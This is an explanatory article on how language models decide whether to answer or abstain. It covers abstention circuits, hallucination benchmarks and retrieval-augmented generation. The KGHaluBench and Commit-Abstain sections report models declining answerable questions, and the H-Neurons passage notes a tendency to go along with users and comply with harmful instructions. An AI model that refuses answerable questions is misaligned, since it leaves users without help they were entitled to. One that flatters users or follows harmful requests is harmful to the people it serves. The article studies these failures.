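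The features also affect recall. When a model retrieves a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry the relevant attribute to the end of the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that the later heads attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced the heads' attention even to a known name.

Recognizing a name is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a particular question about it. Another feature, measured just before the answer begins, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

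### Abstaining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement for the model's MLP layers that was easier to interpret, mapped how the replacement's features influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

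One of their prompts asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model does not recognize. Without the chat format, the model continues the sentence with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologizes and says that it has no record of him. The map suggests the following mechanism:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question, so abstaining is the default.
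2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups and let an answer through.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

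The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently in response to the familiar name. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model abstain. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model abstained without any intervention.

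This is a plausible but incomplete account of one kind of invented citation. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain on the Jordan prompt, and most interventions had to be very strong relative to the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they present are the successes.

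### An unfamiliar name does not always lead to abstention

A model can internally represent a name as unfamiliar and still make up an answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on famous and fabricated athletes. Even at 1.5 billion parameters, a probe could distinguish the two groups almost perfectly, yet the models wrote fluent biographies of the fabricated athletes. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B abstained in all five attempts for 24 of 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, and 7 of 42 famous ones. The prompts therefore allowed abstention, but the Bielik models' internal signal of unfamiliarity did not lead them to abstain.

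*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found two separate directions in Gemma-4-12B. Steering famous names towards "unfamiliar" along the first made the model abstain more often. The second, in later layers, suppressed abstention without changing the familiarity signal. In this model, at least, recognizing a name and declining to answer are separate steps, and a failure at either can lead to an invented answer.

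### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the second step in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones from three datasets. KUQ's unanswerable questions have no definitive answer because they concern things like unsolved problems or future events. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage that lacks the answer. MuSiQue's questions require several documents, one of which is missing. An invented answer is therefore unsupported by what is known about the world in KUQ, and by the supplied text in the other two datasets.

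The researchers measured each model's preference before it produced any text. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unknown", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question *x* is:

> Δ(*x*) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin Δ of +3.25. Because the margin is a difference in logits, the best answering token was about 26 times (*e* to the power 3.25) as likely as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as answers but turned into abstentions.

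The margin partly separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC that averaged 0.811 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. But it favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. On the held-out half of the data, the models leaned towards answering 29.6% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 32.0% of the answerable ones, so a general bias towards answering can't explain both kinds of error.

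#### Finding the components

Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately a sum of their separate contributions. A positive contribution pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 preselected components per model. A gate multiplies a component's output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), while the model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure had three phases:

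1. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, continue with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay closed are labelled "abstention-promoting".
3. From the same starting point, continue with added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stay open are labelled "commitment-promoting".

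Irrelevant components only follow the pressure. The Commit-Abstain Circuit consists of the other components that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs. It contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%), and about a quarter of its members were MLP layers. The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the right sign on 88% of questions.

#### Early commitment, late correction

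When a model correctly abstained on an unanswerable question, the layer-by-layer running total of contributions to the margin rose until about 80% of the way through the layers, then dropped sharply below zero. When a model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then dropped too little to fall below zero. Commitment-promoting components also tended to come earlier. In the first 70% of layers, they outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in all ten models, by 2.5 to 1 on average.

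One KUQ question asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset treats this as an open research problem, but Llama 3B answered yes. A single MLP layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, contributed +8.27 to a final margin of +7.94. Later MLP layers lowered the margin, two of them by more than 2 points each, but not by enough to cancel that contribution.

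Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of circuit components to test their effects. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Amplification | Answerable questions declined, with commitment-promoting components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered, with abstention-promoting components amplified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
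| 3 times | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 10 times | 5.9% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.8% | 26.3% |

Moderately amplifying either group of components moved each error rate in the expected direction, but reducing one type of error increased the other. Tripling the abstention-promoting components raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, and tripling the commitment-promoting ones raised the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 29.6% to 41.8%. The two groups behaved differently at extreme levels of amplification, which the researchers take as evidence that the corrective components are too weak to guarantee abstention by themselves.

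The moderate amplification is better evidence than the extreme amplification, whose results may have a simpler explanation. Multiplying a component's output by 1,000 could easily make a model produce nonsense, which would count as answering because every token outside the list of 17 does. That would eliminate false abstentions and leave the other error rate unchanged. In seven of the ten models, that rate did end within half a point of its original value.

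The labels are also easy to misread, because they depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on which way it pushes. In the researchers' own example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering both times. A component that did nothing on answerable questions and subtracted 3 on unanswerable ones would be "commitment-promoting", even though it pushes against answering only when the question is unanswerable, which is what a good abstention mechanism should do.

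This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also cut the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components apparently hold much of the model's information about answerability, including some that restrains it from answering. The layer-by-layer totals are better evidence than the component labels for the account in which correction comes late and is too weak.

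#### Using the circuit to decide

Adding up the separate contributions may lose information that another program could use to make better decisions. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin. A similar network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit reached about 69%, no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. On two datasets the network had not seen, the average gain was 6.9 points. The method also worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

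Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, with false abstentions falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published accuracy and the even split of the test questions imply that the share of unanswerable questions that still got an answer fell only from 29.6% to about 25%. The network therefore improves decisions about when to answer, but it prevents only about one in six unsupported answers.

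### Does the model know that it does not know?

Nguyen and colleagues describe these errors as a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the signal is present but the model answers anyway. Similarly, *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons associated with hallucination and found that amplifying them made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading contexts and comply with harmful instructions. These neurons, which emerge during pretraining, seem to encode a general tendency to go along with the user.

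The steering results may also partly reflect a general tendency of this kind. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed directions from pairs of questions that differed in one respect, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about a made-up title. They also computed directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for one cause of abstention also changed how often the model abstained for the other two. A direction that makes a model say "I don't know" may therefore represent a general tendency to decline as much as missing knowledge.

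A decodable signal may also reflect the question more than the model's knowledge. Questions about the future or unsolved problems often have recognizable wording, which a probe could detect without any information about what the model has learned. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's internal states. Probes on the other model generally did about as well as probes on the model itself, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the factual questions where they differed, using a model's own states gave a small but consistent advantage of about 5%, and in mathematics it gave none. So a model's states contain some information specific to that model about whether recall will succeed, but much of what probes detect is how hard the question is for models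 in general.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the parameters of the leading commercial ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the main exception, and it is two years old. First-token measures are also less reliable for models that reason at length before answering, since the decision to abstain may come much later. Itai and colleagues ease this concern somewhat, as they found that steering had nearly the same effects on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and off. The Commit-Abstain study also covers only unanswerable questions, not ones like "What does PGGB stand for?", which has an answer that the model may not have learned.

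An answer can also be false when recall succeeds. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated false answers that draw on a strong association with the subject from those that do not. For example, a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago can help a model answer some questions about him, but it can also lead the model to state, falsely, that he was born there. To classify each error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. By this test, 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors relied on such an association.

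A probe on the last token separated true answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93. For associated errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.69, and the answer's probability did no better than chance. When trained to abstain on examples of each, the model abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 33% of new associated ones. Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, where users have the least reason to be suspicious. Because these errors arise through the same internal process as correct recall, Cheang and colleagues recommend also checking answers against outside sources.

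## How often do models make up answers when they have no source to consult?

Published hallucination rates from closed-book tests, which check answers against real-world facts, range from a few percent to about 90%. The rates depend on the model, but also on the subject of the questions and the denominator researchers use.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all the questions, 25% of the answers it gave, and 50% of the questions it did not get right. Researchers publish all three measures as a "hallucination rate", so two rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

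### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about non-existent things are the easiest to score, since any informative answer must be made up. Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench from 62,411 names of non-existent things, made by recombining real names. For technical terms, they joined pieces of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", to make new ones like "entermolecule". They then replaced half of the words in a real term with these invented words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For entities such as events and conferences, they joined a phrase that recurs in real names of that kind ("Battle for") to a rarer word from the same category, producing "Battle for Wagner".

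Some recombined names are real, so Jung and Gonen searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public training corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there. They also removed some names that followed overused patterns, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. A name missing from Dolma could still be real, and Dolma's text ends in 2023. They searched the web for a sample of 2,260 names, and 4.6% seemed to exist. Excluding these changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.12 percentage points.

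One problem is that some of the invented entities are not very specific. "Delta Air train crash", for example, could be read as a loose description of a real accident. Two human raters gave the invented entities 2.6 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.6 for real entities, but found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real terms.

Jung and Gonen put each name into several kinds of question. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model abstained in each reply, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model did not abstain. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. The table gives average rates for six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The averages for dates and places are calculated from the results for each model.

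| What the question asks | Example | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there anything called "X"? | 16.2% |
| Date | When was "X" first introduced? | 22.0% |
| Place | Where did "X" take place? | 28.7% |
| Meaning | What does "X" mean? | 33.4% |

Gemma 3 12B raises all of these averages because it answered 86.7% of the questions about meaning. Without it, the rates would be 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning, so the gap would remain.

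### Why the wording of the question matters

Only the question about existence leaves open whether the thing is real. The other questions falsely assume that it is, and models often accept that assumption. The same model may say a term doesn't exist when a user asks directly, but define it when the user asks what it means.

But the false premise can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly confirmed the existence of 10.0% of the names but gave a date for only 1.4%. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places allow fewer plausible answers than questions about meaning. A question about meaning also lets a model work out an answer from the parts of the name. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can easily explain "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, as a skin reaction to the drug. This counts as a hallucination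 unless the model presents it as a guess, though it seems less harmful than a fabricated date.

Jung and Gonen count a reply as an abstention if it declines to give a date or place but still treats the thing as real, so their rates for dates and places may understate how often models accept the false premise.

Google's commercial models show the same pattern. These results come from samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

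| Model | Terms, existence | Terms, meaning | Entities, existence | Entities, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, almost always recognized that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but it still made up meanings for two in five invented terms when asked what they meant. It also did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight combinations of question type and kind of name, so a newer version is not always more reliable.

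Made-up answers can be detailed. When Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B replied that it was "also known as the 'North Tarrytown train disaster'" and placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Qwen 3 8B said that there did not appear to be such an event, but then made up a story about a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The second reply counts as an abstention, so its invented story isn't counted in the hallucination rate.

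### Larger and specialized models

Larger models did not consistently make up fewer answers. In the Qwen 3 family, the average rate over terms, entities and the four question types fell from 21.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7.0% at 14 billion, but rose to 18.3% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 21.7%, compared with 8.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, although those two models also differ in version.

The small models' rates are low partly because these models are reluctant to answer questions in general. Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about common, real things and found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented names, also tended to abstain more on real ones. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench.

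Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, answered 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, while the general model Gemma 3 4B answered 90.1%. But BioMistral 7B did worse than the general Mistral model it came from (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did the legal model SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). Specialist training may make unfamiliar technical words look more familiar, though the results don't test this directly.

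### Obscure things that do exist

Users rarely ask about random combinations of words and are much more likely to ask about something real but obscure. Jung and Gonen argue that invented names can stand in for such cases. They collected real names with at most 15 matches in Dolma and compared how often models abstained on these rare names and on invented ones, across eight models, four question types, and both terms and entities. Abstention rates for rare and invented names had a correlation of 0.777, compared with 0.306 for common and invented names.

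Models also abstained in similar ways on rare and invented names. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for more context or suggesting the user had made a typo. They compared the mix of types using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For the median model, the distance was 0.09 between invented and rare names, and over 0.4 between either group and common names.

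Fan and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion in a separate experiment with 350 short questions, run alongside their main benchmark of long conversations. In art and research, models tended to abstain when asked about fabricated items but invent answers about real, obscure ones. The questions followed the same templates for both. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, one question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real artwork by Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a fabricated artwork attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte.

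The two results are compatible, because a correlation measures whether two rates rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If three models abstained on 90%, 70% and 50% of fabricated items, and on 50%, 30% and 10% of obscure real ones, the correlation would be perfect, yet each model would abstain 40 percentage points more often on the fabricated items. Invented names can therefore help to rank models by how often they will abstain on rare subjects, but they can't show how often those models will be wrong about them. PhantomBench's comparison doesn't measure this either, because it records whether a model abstained on a rare name, not whether its answers were correct.

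The two studies also differ in what they count as obscure. A name with a handful of matches in a corpus of billions of documents may be practically indistinguishable from an invented one. A paper with 30 citations probably appears in more documents, since other papers list its title in their references. Fan and colleagues suggest that such partial familiarity is dangerous because a guess has some chance of being right. This fits the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could override the model's default of not answering, even though the model lacked the requested fact.

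Familiarity may also explain some of the variation within PhantomBench. The more closely an invented name resembled the real name it was based on, the more often models described it as real, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The evidence from Fan and colleagues is narrower because they wrote only 50 questions per category, and only the art and research questions allow a clean comparison. Their history, geography and science questions mix obscure items with fabricated ones.

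### Does reasoning help?

Evidence is divided on whether reasoning helps models recognize when they don't know something. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice what they don't know. However, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question in AbstentionBench and, according to Jung and Gonen, found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

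Jung and Gonen's own results show the same pattern. GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, wrongly confirmed the existence of only 4.1% of invented terms at its low reasoning setting, but answered 54.8% of questions about what the terms meant and 72.7% of questions about places. DeepSeek-R1 32B had similar rates. These results are only weak evidence that reasoning is the cause, because the non-reasoning models in the comparison mostly come from other companies and differ in many other ways.

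When GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning was raised to the medium setting, its rate of made-up answers to questions about where invented terms came from fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. The improvement may not be real, because the rate covers only finished replies, and at that setting the model finished only a quarter of its replies to those questions before reaching the length limit.

Fan and colleagues controlled the comparison better by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often on their short questions, especially about obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. AbstentionBench's finding therefore does not hold for every model, and the effect probably depends on how a developer trains a model to reason.

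### What abstaining costs

Questions about invented names can't measure how often models decline questions they could have answered, since declining is always right for an invented name. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about real things instead. They drew the subjects at random from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked triples such as (museum, opened in, 1987). In each question, they asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, birthplace and children.

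The checking has three stages:

1. A small language model identifies abstentions.
2. A program compares every other reply with a description of the subject from Wikipedia. If the two have too little in common in meaning and vocabulary, the reply counts as a hallucination about the subject as a whole.
3. If the reply passes, language models check whether it states each of the three facts correctly.

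The second stage agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The table breaks down the replies of seven models after that stage, as shares of all questions. The figures are calculated from the published abstention and hallucination rates.

| Model | Matched the subject | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |
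| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.2% | 55.9% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.1% | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5% | 49.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% |

Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B described the right subject equally often, but Llama abstained on many of the questions where Gemma made something up. Abstaining therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the number of subjects Llama got right. GPT-5 mini hallucinated much less than GPT-4.1 mini, but it also gave far fewer matching answers, nearly two fewer for every hallucination it avoided. A model that abstains often can still be inaccurate when it does answer. GPT-OSS 20B declined more than half of the questions and hallucinated on about half of the rest.

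The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was much more likely than the smaller one to describe things that do not exist, but on real subjects it hallucinated slightly less and gave far more matching answers.

Robertson and colleagues report hallucinations about the subject as a share of the replies that did not abstain, which gives 60.2% for Gemma 2 9B and 43.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. As shares of all questions, the figures are 58.7% and 30.0%, and the gap between the models grows from about 17 percentage points to 29. Users can judge from the first measure how far to trust an answer they receive, but it hides much of the benefit of abstaining.

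The models still made errors on details even when they recognized the subject. On average, the ten commercial models hallucinated about the whole subject in 13% of the replies that did not abstain, compared with 55% for the five smallest open models. The corresponding rates for the three requested facts were 29% and 52%. These fact-level rates include omissions, which Robertson and colleagues score as errors, so the rates of invented details must be lower.

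### AA-Omniscience and the current frontier models

The most recent closed-book figures for leading models come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its original 6,000 questions came from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

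Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

> hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so the rate measures only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. For example, a model with an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70% fails to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 70% of those, or about 22% of all questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* misdescribes the rate as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts", which, taken literally, would always be 100%.

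The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it answers 70 correctly, still gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate doubles to 20/30, or 67%.

A similar but smaller change occurred between two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. Because correct and wrong answers increased by the same amount, the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, did not change.

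The next table adds the leading models on version 1.1. The last column is calculated from the others, except for Fable 5.2, where both that column and the hallucination rate follow from its accuracy and its net score of 67.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
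| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 1.1 | At most about 65% | 4% | At most 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score of any model tested. When it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not, but it gets so many right that only about one answer in eight is wrong. Models have improved rapidly over the past year. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test first appeared in November 2025, the frontier models with positive net scores were only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones.

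The two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The rate is measured only over questions a model failed to answer correctly, so these models gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. Their accuracy must be well below Fable 5.2's, however, because settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of only about 65% to reach 64.

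Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder. The change of test version can't explain much of the fall to 4%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' accuracy, but the hallucination rate excludes questions a model answers correctly. Memorized test questions are also unlikely to explain the recent scores. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' results on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

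A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it abstains on most questions. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

The better choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 for closed-book questions depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, and Fable 5.2 scores higher. If a wrong answer would hurt a user several times as much as a right one would help, they might do better with Gemini 4, which declines more questions but makes at most a third as many errors.

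## How does text in the prompt change the answer?

Grounding adds the missing fact to the prompt when someone asks for it. The model's parameters stay the same, but it continues a different text, which changes the probability of every token in its answer.

### Two probability distributions

A closed-book model draws its answer from P(answer | question), the probability of each possible answer given the question alone. An open-book model draws from P(answer | question, context). Because a model writes one token at a time, either probability is a product of many smaller ones. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write the open-book version for an answer with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in essentially this form:

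> P(answer | question, context) = P(*a*₁ | question, context) × P(*a*₂ | *a*₁, question, context) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁, question, context)

Suppose a model is asked when the Orvale Harbour Museum, an invented example, opened. Assume that each year is a single token, that only "1987" and "1992" have a non-negligible probability, and that training on text about other museums has made "1992" more likely. Each token's probability is *e* to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity for both tokens.

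| Prompt | Logit of "1987" | Logit of "1992" | Probability of "1987" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Question and museum passage | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |

The passage makes "1987" the more likely answer, but the logit for "1992" is unchanged, and that answer still has a 38% chance. Ordinary decoding doesn't remove tokens that the passage doesn't support. Grounding therefore makes supported answers more probable, usually by a lot, but leaves the others possible.

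Longer answers have a further weakness because, as the formula shows, each token depends on the answer so far as well as on the passage. Hu and colleagues traced how much each fragment of an answer drew on earlier text, and found that hallucinated fragments drew more on the model's own preceding words and less on the supplied passage. For example, a model answering from the museum passage could write "a former customs house designed by". A name would naturally come next, but the passage doesn't give one.

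### From a collection of documents to an answer

Users seldom have the right passage to hand, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds one for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the idea as a sum over all documents *d* in a collection:

> P(answer | question, collection) = sum of P(answer | question, *d*) × P(*d* | question, collection)

The last factor is the weight that the retriever gives to document *d*. If it gives the Orvale passage a weight of 0.8 and a useless passage 0.2, the probability of "1987" is 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 52%. That is ten percentage points lower than if the Orvale passage had all the weight. The sum is a simplification, since many systems put several passages in one prompt and generate a single answer from all of them.

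A typical system has six steps, and each can introduce its own kind of error:

1. Split the documents into passages. A cut in the wrong place can leave a passage that begins "It opened in 1987" without the name of the museum.
2. Retrieve candidates. A common method converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and selects the passages with the most similar lists. A passage about a different harbour museum may look very similar and contain nothing useful.
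3. Rank the candidates and keep the best few. The right passage may fall just below the cut-off.
4. Build the prompt from the passages and the question. The system may shorten a passage to make it fit, or leave out the dates that would show which of two passages is current.
5. Add an instruction to use only the passages and to say when they lack the answer. A vague instruction lets the model mix in parametric knowledge.
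6. Generate the answer. The model may misread the passage, repeat a fact from training instead, or add unsupported details.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an account of tests on news questions in February 2026, reports that a question is harder to answer correctly when it contains a mistaken name.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the effects of good and bad retrieval on the same questions. They asked Google's Gemma3-27B trivia questions without any documents and separated those it answered correctly from the rest. They then asked each question again with one document. A relevant document contained the answer or part of the evidence for it, a distracting one was similar to the question but unhelpful, and a random one came from another question.

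| Document supplied | Correct alone: correct / wrong / abstained | Not correct alone: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% / 6.5% / 3.1% | 65.2% / 27.8% / 7.0% |
| Distracting | 8.5% / 29.7% / 61.8% | 0.7% / 25.1% / 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% / 0.7% / 97.6% | 0% / 1.9% / 98.1% |

When the model could not answer a question alone, adding a relevant document led to a correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The model still answered more than a quarter of these questions wrongly, though some of the documents held only part of the evidence. When given a distracting document, the model gave wrong answers to 29.7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A retrieval error can therefore lead a model to give a false answer that it would not have given without the document.

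The base version of Gemma3-27B, which had no chat training, still answered 79.5% of those questions correctly when given a distracting document. So the chat model's dependence on supplied text seems to come largely from later training, which also made it abstain far more often when the text didn't help.

#### How much does the instruction do?

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) separated the effect of the passage from that of the instruction by changing one at a time. Six open models answered 200 questions twice, once with a passage that agreed with the memorized answer and once with a passage that contradicted it. The researchers then measured how probable the same answer tokens were under an altered prompt.

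Telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge made surprisingly little difference. The tokens kept a median of about 86% of their probability when the passage agreed with the memorized answer and 69% when it contradicted it. Swapping in an unrelated passage lowered the log-probability 22 times as much as the instruction did, also at the median.

The instruction matters more when two answers compete. Reversing it changed the odds between the passage's answer and the memorized one by a factor of at least four in every model. But a stricter instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge raised the average score on contradictory passages by only 3.4 points on one test and 1.2 on another. "Use only the passages" is worth including in the prompt, but most of the improvement comes from having the right passage there.

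### Copying and recalling inside the model

Only attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so anything the passage contributes to an answer must pass through them. MLP layers supply much of what a model recalls from training. *FACTUM* (2026) therefore treats attention as the pathway for supplied text and the MLP layers as the main pathway for stored knowledge, which is a useful approximation.

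Some attention heads specialize in copying from the context. When a model produces a token, these "retrieval heads" concentrate their attention on an earlier occurrence of that token in the context (*DySCO*, 2026). Typically, fewer than 5% of heads do this. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found a small set of them in every long-context model it studied. The base models already had these heads, so pretraining alone produces them.

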